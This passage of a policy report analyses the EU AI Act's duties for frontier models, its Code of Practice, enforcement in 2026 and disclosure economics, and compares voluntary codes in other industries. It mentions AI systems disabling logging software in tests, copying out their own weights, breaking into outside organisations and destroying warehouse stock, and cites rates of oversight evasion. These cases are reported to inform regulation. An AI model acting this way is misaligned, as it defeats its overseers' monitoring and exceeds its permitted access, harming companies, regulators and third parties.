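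*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four additional duties: testing the model, including with simulated attacks; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so the company from the California example, with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, would have all four.

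The threshold may soon cover too many companies. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urge the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest it. The Code calls for so much work on each model that applying it to hundreds would be hard.

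### The framework and the risk assessment

Article 55 does not specify how thoroughly a company must test a model or what counts as "without undue delay." The safety and security chapter of the Code specifies both for companies that sign it.

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must set out tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. At least once a year, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any failure to follow it.

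Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. The company must also look for other risks, for example to public health or democratic processes.

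For each risk, the company works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with its tiers, which must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose a company's tiers for cyberattacks run from helping a novice, to finding new vulnerabilities unaided, to breaking into a well-defended network. If its model falls just short of the last tier, the company may still need that tier's safeguards, because it has to add a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed.

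If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. California's law lacks this substantive limit. The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk itself, but the Code requires it to justify them to the AI Office.

### The report to the AI Office

The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version first. The public may therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

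The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must contain all test results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how the company ran and scored the tests, and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company must also attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any others that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

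In the earlier example, a model switched off its logging software in 12 of 200 test tasks. A random sample of five transcripts would include none of those 12 failures about 73% of the time. The AI Office would then depend on the company to report the failures in its results and to recognise that those transcripts matter. But the AI Office could ask for a larger sample, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no stated right to do.

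A signatory must update its Model Report when something undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident or a new ability. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The duty to send a Model Report begins when the company releases the model. The AI Office would therefore receive no Model Report for a model used only in-house, although California would receive summaries of the company's risk assessments.

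### Outside evaluators

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified outsiders test it. The outside evaluators must be financially independent of the company, and they need adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate period for most tests.

There are two exceptions. A company may proceed without outsiders if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment, but the company must know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.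 Since the new model must not score materially higher than the reference model on capability tests, this second exception should not help a company that is releasing its most capable model yet.

After releasing a model, the company must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to it. The company may not retaliate against researchers who publish their findings and follow basic security and privacy rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is one of the few parts of the Code that could give the public evidence the company did not produce.

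### Incident deadlines

The Code sets the deadline for an incident report by the kind of harm. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own;
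- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a standard form, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

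These categories are much broader than California's. A signatory would have five days to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had yet been hurt, a case California's law doesn't cover. In Europe, a company would probably also have to report the warehouse agent that destroyed $200 million of stock without injuring anyone, because that is serious harm to property. The Code gives companies longer to report deaths than New York does, which allows 72 hours. It seems odd that a company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, though the link between a model and a death may take longer to establish.

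### What the public sees

Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Even then, they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards if disclosed. A company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report, so publishing a summary would not reduce any risk.

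| Document | What the regulator gets | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | The published summary | The whole summary |
| Technical documentation | On request | Nothing |
| Information for firms building on the model | On request, as part of wider documentation | Nothing; it goes to those firms |
| Safety framework | Unredacted copy | A summary, if necessary for dealing with systemic risk |
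| Model Report | Full report, normally by release | A summary, under the same condition |
| Incident report | Initial, interim and final reports | Nothing |

California law requires the largest American companies to publish a framework and transparency reports anyway, and Europeans can read them. But the law does not cover a company whose largest model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the public may see only that company's training summary and whatever it chooses to release.

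### What signing changes

A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Complying with such a standard would create a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. The Act does not give the Code that effect, so signing it helps a provider show compliance but does not protect it from investigation.

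The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them, which the Commission assesses. The Act does not specify those means. Meta could, for example, submit its own framework and test results and explain how they satisfy each part of Article 55. It would not have to follow the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, but it would have to persuade the Commission that it reported without undue delay.

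The Code may become the standard even for companies that reject it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, so this view is informed but not official. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the Code came out that its safety chapter might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. If both are right, the Code already influences companies that never agreed to it. The reason would be the regulator's power to fine them, rather than the example set by companies that signed.

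### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or have others do so.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding through a formal decision and close the matter. Similarly, in California, a company's framework becomes enforceable when the company publishes it.

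Under the Act, the Commission may "request" these measures, but it can fine a company that refuses. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In each case, it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

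For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Removing a model from the European market could cost a large company more than the fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor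 a model's use after release.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required training summary or had ignored informal inquiries. Euractiv had earlier found that many companies provided little or no information on their training data. This is a poor result, because the summary is the only document that every provider must publish and the duty had been in effect for a year. Companies that do not answer a request risk a second request and then a fine.

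Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Cornelißen (2026) likewise reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the August letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

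In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests concerned OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. In November the Commission further asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these steps was a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

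Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a company's testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that the rules don't cover an unreleased model under test. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development", and the Code applies throughout a model's life, including before release.

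The Commission's position seems stronger where the company has already released the model, or an earlier version of it, in the EU than where the model is entirely new. The Commission can publish guidelines on how it reads the Act, but it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Confidential reporting and public trust

There are good security reasons to keep much of a Model Report private, because it may describe exactly how a company's filters work or include transcripts in which a model without safeguards helps plan an attack. Companies are also likely to write more candidly for a regulator that must protect their trade secrets than for a public that includes competitors and people who might sue them.

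The drawback is that the public has to trust the AI Office as well as the companies. In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the activities of one of its agents, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen points out that the date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on time. The Commission may not want to prejudice an investigation, but the date alone would hardly help an attacker.

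Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, also complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other civil society groups raise the more basic objection that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories therefore want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Publishing more declarations would not solve this problem. In 2025, the Code's chairs had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and for better pay and faster hiring to attract technical experts.

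The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Members of the public and firms that build on a model can complain about suspected violations through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Those firms receive some documentation, but an ordinary citizen would have to base a complaint largely on press reports and whatever the company had published.

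There is a strong case for keeping test transcripts and security measures secret, but a much weaker one for basic facts about enforcement. The AI Office could publish the number of incident reports by type, the share that arrived on time, and which models outsiders had tested, without revealing how to defeat a safeguard. The Code's safety chapter has no equivalent to California's annual anonymised reports on incidents.

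## What economic theory and other industries show about disclosure

The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all assume that frontier developers would tell outsiders too little unless required to. But in 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a firm will reveal everything it knows about its product without any legal duty, even when the news is bad. Frontier AI does not meet most of those conditions, and the unmet conditions help show which duties are worth having. Researchers have also measured the results of voluntary codes and disclosure laws in other industries.

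### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller can mislead buyers by keeping quiet. He assumed that sellers do not lie and that buyers can check any statement for free after the sale. Suppose a seller offers a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by saying "at least three". For the same reason, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number.

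Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of his data but cannot falsify it. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that the salesman left it out because it was very unfavourable. The salesman then has no reason to leave anything out.

Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay more for a safer model. Customers know the five scores but not which company has which, so they assume a silent company has the average score of all the silent ones.

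| Companies still silent | What customers assume about each | Companies that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | None |

Every company except the worst discloses, and customers can work out the score of the worst one anyway.

Now suppose disclosure loses a company the equivalent of 15 points through staff time, lost secrets or legal risk. The 100-point company keeps 85 and the 80-point company keeps 65, both more than the 60 they would get by staying silent. Once they have disclosed, silence is worth 40, so the 60-point company discloses too and keeps 45. Silence is then worth 30 to the two remaining companies. The 40-point company would keep only 25 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, as does the 20-point company. Customers treat both as 30-point companies, which underrates the better one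 and overrates the worse one.

This outcome also depends on how suspicious customers are to begin with. If they had treated every silent company as a 20 from the start, the 40 would have disclosed, because 25 is better than 20. Sceptical customers can therefore get information that trusting ones would not.

If Grossman's assumptions held for AI, a law against lying would be enough. California could keep its ban on misleading statements and stop requiring frameworks and transparency reports, since companies would publish that material anyway.

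### Where the argument fails in AI

Outsiders can't easily check what an AI company says about safety. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is much closer to the doctor's claim. Even a precise test score means little to someone who does not know how the company ran the test.

Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to see. A carmaker doesn't have to prove that its cars are well built if it pays for every breakdown, and buyers will distrust a carmaker that offers less than full coverage. The equivalent for an AI company would be a promise to pay for whatever harm its model causes. That could work for ordinary faults, but it would not be credible for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company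 owns.

Outsiders also may not know whether a company has any bad news to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models sellers whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from a seller with no result. Suppose there are ten AI companies, two at each of the five scores, and only one of each pair has tested its model. Disclosure is free, but the five untested companies have nothing to disclose. If the tested companies with scores of 20 and 40 also stay silent, outsiders can't tell them apart from the untested ones. The average score of these seven silent companies is about 51, so neither of the two tested companies would gain by disclosing its score. A duty to publish test results would not affect a company that avoided testing. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better than the American laws do, because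 it requires signatories to test for particular risks.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds that the salesman will then report the most favourable items. If a company has run ten safety tests and the public will read about only three, the company will report its best three. If those scores are 95, 92 and 90, a careful reader can infer that the other seven are no higher than 90, but can't tell whether one of them is 15.

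Legal risk discourages disclosure in the same way as the 15-point cost in the example. A company that admits its model evaded monitoring in 12 of 200 tests gives evidence to anyone who sues after an accident. In California, making precise commitments in a framework also carries legal risk. Companies with middling results have the most reason to stay quiet, since disclosure would expose them to legal risk with little benefit.

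Perhaps the largest gap is that most of the people at risk are not customers. In both 1981 models, buyers pay more for quality because they benefit from it. Most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would never have bought the model, and its customers have little reason to pay extra to make such an attack less likely. Customers do care whether a model leaks their data or deletes their files, so market pressure should produce more disclosure about those risks.

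Unraveling is incomplete even in a much simpler setting. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post the hygiene grade from an official inspection. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, uses inspections from 2007 to 2013 and finds that only 58% of those after the change led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse grades generally disclosed less, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the best were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants withheld their grades to signal confidence, while weaker A restaurants used the grade to stand out. If AI companies behave the same way, readers who take silence as proof of poor safety will sometimes be wrong.

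### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Companies may also restrain themselves because they expect a law if they do not. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that the public needs time and money to organise, gather information and lobby. An industry can therefore prevent a law by doing enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

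A simplified example shows how both sides can gain from voluntary measures. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost the public 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, less than the campaign would cost. The public then gains 7 instead of 6 without campaigning, and the companies avoid a stricter law. If the measures were worth only 5, the law would add another 5, and the public would campaign for it.

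Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence that firms cut toxic releases when regulation became more likely, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of that likelihood. A company that promises more about safety while legislators are debating a bill is behaving as the model predicts. If the bill fails, the model gives less reason to expect the company to continue doing so.

The public does worse if it overestimates what the companies' measures are worth. If they appear to be worth 7 but deliver only 2, the public calls off the campaign and ends up with 2 instead of 6. Lyon, one of the model's three authors, argues in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that industry self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because dissatisfied citizens can still press for a law. But citizens must first notice that something is wrong, and in AI most of the evidence they would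 need is inside the companies. Even a law that required only disclosure, and left every safeguard voluntary, would help because companies would find it harder to forestall regulation with empty promises.

Lyon is more critical of voluntary programmes that governments sponsor. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes, but it gave up by June after fierce opposition. Later that year it offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. If an industry expects such a mild programme to follow a failed bill, it has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate itself. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, likewise suggests that such agreements may be weak tools used when political opposition rules out stronger ones. Six AI companies signed the September accord at the White House while Congress was working on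 federal bills. Whether the accord was a useful concession or a weak substitute depends partly on how likely those bills were to pass without it.

A large firm's voluntary step can also make a law more likely. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that damage the ozone layer. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont, the world's largest producer, volunteered to stop making them entirely. By June 1990 governments had changed the agreement to require a complete phase-out. Lyon explains that DuPont had shown regulators that substitutes were feasible. It also led the market for those substitutes, so it gained the most from the stricter rule.

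Something similar happened in California, where the legislature made the largest developers' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. A company that already pays for extensive safety tests has a reason to welcome a law that makes its rivals pay too. In both cases one or a few large firms set the standard, but a government had to make the others follow. The CFC rule was much more exact than California's, because an official can measure how many tonnes of CFCs a factory makes.

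### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The American chemical industry provides the best-studied test of a voluntary code. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the public blamed the whole industry. The share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

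The codes specified which activities companies should carry out but not what results they should achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could meet by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

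*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code had reduced pollution. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that federal law requires factories to report. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared every facility with others of its size and type. Firms that joined started out dirtier than their sector's average and then improved more slowly than firms that stayed out.

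The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so their results don't establish that the code made members worse. But they found no evidence that it helped. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, and the decline sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined. They also describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. A joint AI commitment could also hide differences between companies if outsiders give every signatory equal credit.

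Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found worse results in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which tracked 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. Dirtier firms may have been more likely to join, which would make the code look worse than it was. To allow for this, they used factors that predict joining but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

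In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a very different result for accidents. They estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but both methods show one.

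A likely explanation is that an accident hurts the company itself, by destroying equipment, injuring workers and making the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary AI commitments should work best against problems that hurt developers themselves, such as the theft of model weights, and worst against harm that falls on outsiders and is hard to trace.

In 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 it required all members to obtain third-party certification. Two later studies found no measurable improvement, although certification should have fixed the main weakness critics had identified. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic,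 Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

These results are discouraging for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, which will test a developer against its own framework. Similarly, a certifier can confirm that a chemical company has a sound management system while its emissions stay the same. Unlike Responsible Care certification, though, the Illinois audits are a legal duty backed by fines.

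Under Responsible Care, as in frontier AI, companies set their own targets, one firm's disaster damages the reputation of all, and the worst accidents could kill many people. But the association had about 180 members, whereas the handful of frontier AI developers can watch each other more closely. In that respect AI is more like nuclear power, where the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a much better reputation than Responsible Care. King and Lenox attribute the institute's success partly to the federal regulator behind it. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Nuclear operators also competed little with each other, whereas AI companies are racing. None of the three US state laws lets a regulator shut down a frontier model, though the European Commission has something close to that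 power.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of what compulsory disclosure can do. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display, and most of its large cities soon required them to do so. In a 2003 study, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

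They obtained the last figure by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after 1998. They also compared foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which a hygiene grade should not affect. The result had a large influence on policy. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted grading afterwards. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the debates they identified.

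Ho and colleagues reproduced the original figure and then showed why it was unreliable. The 2003 study used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling by 1998. The original method showed the same "effect" in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The method also assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and made a fairer comparison, the effect disappeared.

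Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the fall was clear only against central and northern California and was insignificant against the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak explains the regional pattern more simply, and the 20% figure no longer seems reliable.

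The grades may still have worked. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. In an earlier version of the paper, they warned that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so better study designs can't detect even a substantial effect. This problem will be much worse for frontier AI. If a transparency law cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, decades of data would probably not reveal the change. Researchers will have to study more frequent events, such as security breaches or failures in testing.

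There is better evidence that customers use grades when they see them while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second. But grades can become less informative over time. The Transparency Policy Project notes evidence that inspectors grew more lenient, with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

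Of these industries, restaurants are the least similar to frontier AI. A county inspects thousands of businesses against one checklist, and the diner who reads the grade is the person who might get ill. AI has no agreed checklist, and the developer does most of the inspecting. The Yelp result is still relevant to companies choosing between AI products, since they could use a simple comparison if someone credible produced one.

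### Clinical-trial results

A pharmaceutical company testing a drug is in much the same position as an AI company testing a model. Each pays for the test, sees the data first, and loses money if the result is bad. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law requiring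 these reports.

Large sponsors did better than small ones, and commercial sponsors did better than academic ones. This is mildly encouraging for AI laws because they apply mainly to rich companies with legal departments. Still, the poor overall record shows that a deadline achieves little when nobody enforces it. A year after the EU began requiring training summaries, some developers had not published theirs, which looks less unusual beside this record.

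Sponsors must also register a trial near its start, so outsiders can see when a result is missing. The researchers could count the late trials without help from the companies. AI developers don't have to register their safety tests in advance, so if a company ran a worrying test and never mentioned it, nobody outside could count it as missing. A confidential register of planned tests, with results due by a fixed date, would make it harder for a company with a bad result to pass as one that had not tested.

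### Whether anyone reads disclosures

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails, whatever the industry. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and people must notice it, read it, understand it and then make a better decision. Most people skip such documents, and those who try to read them face many others from banks, doctors and websites. Each new disclosure makes the rest less likely to get attention.

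They also think disclosure does harm by replacing stronger rules. Disclosure costs governments little and provokes less opposition than a ban or a safety standard, so legislators can appear to act without solving the problem. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits this description fairly well, though the choice in 2025 may have been between a disclosure law and no law.

Other evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that nursing-home ratings had minimal effect on patients' choices. Another study they cite found that public report cards on heart surgery reduced overall welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. AI developers could similarly prefer tests that their models are likely to pass.

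The main reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that ordinary people don't have to read the disclosures themselves. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection data let expert intermediaries examine whether a food safety programme works and explain the results to consumers. In AI, the intermediaries would be independent researchers, journalists, insurers and large corporate customers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection applies much less to a system card that a small number of specialists read than to a privacy notice meant for the general public.

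Experts need standard data, though, so that they can do their own calculations instead of relying on a company's summary. King and Lenox used such data to show that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, and they had it only because a separate law made every large factory report its emissions of each chemical in the same form. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Ho and colleagues got their data from state hospital records, and DeVito and colleagues got theirs from a public register.

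Under the AI laws, developers mostly publish summaries. If one developer reports "low rates of oversight evasion" and another reports "no significant concerns", even an expert can't tell which model is safer. The machine-readable format that Illinois requires will help researchers collect the summaries but will not make companies run the same tests. A few standard figures would be more useful, such as how often a model evaded monitoring on an agreed set of tasks, along with the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

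## Scorecards of what the companies publish

Several research groups now read what AI companies publish and turn it into scores that customers, journalists and legislators can compare. These document audits make vague or missing information easier to spot. But the researchers mostly see the same documents as everyone else, so they usually can't tell whether a company's statements are true.

### How a document audit works

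To make a scorecard, researchers write a list of indicators, collect documents, score each company on each indicator, and normally let the companies respond before adding up the points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The team, mostly at Stanford University, asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did. The team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent that often found material the researchers had missed.

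Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to give its first response. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points.

One indicator, worth one point, covers whether the developer runs a public "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and whether the bounty includes the model. OpenAI got the point because it described its programme in detail, while Anthropic got no point because it left out key terms. The score depends only on what the company discloses, regardless of how generous the programme is.

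The nonprofit SaferAI uses a finer scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, based only on their safety frameworks. For each criterion, a company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

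One of these criteria is whether a company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI got 50%, because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

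The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, including safety test results, news reports and answers to its own survey, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas. The institute gave them 37 indicators but let them decide how much each one should count.

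### What companies disclose least

The 13 companies in the Stanford index averaged 40.69 out of 100. They disclosed much more about how customers may use a model than about how they built it or what happens after release.

| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
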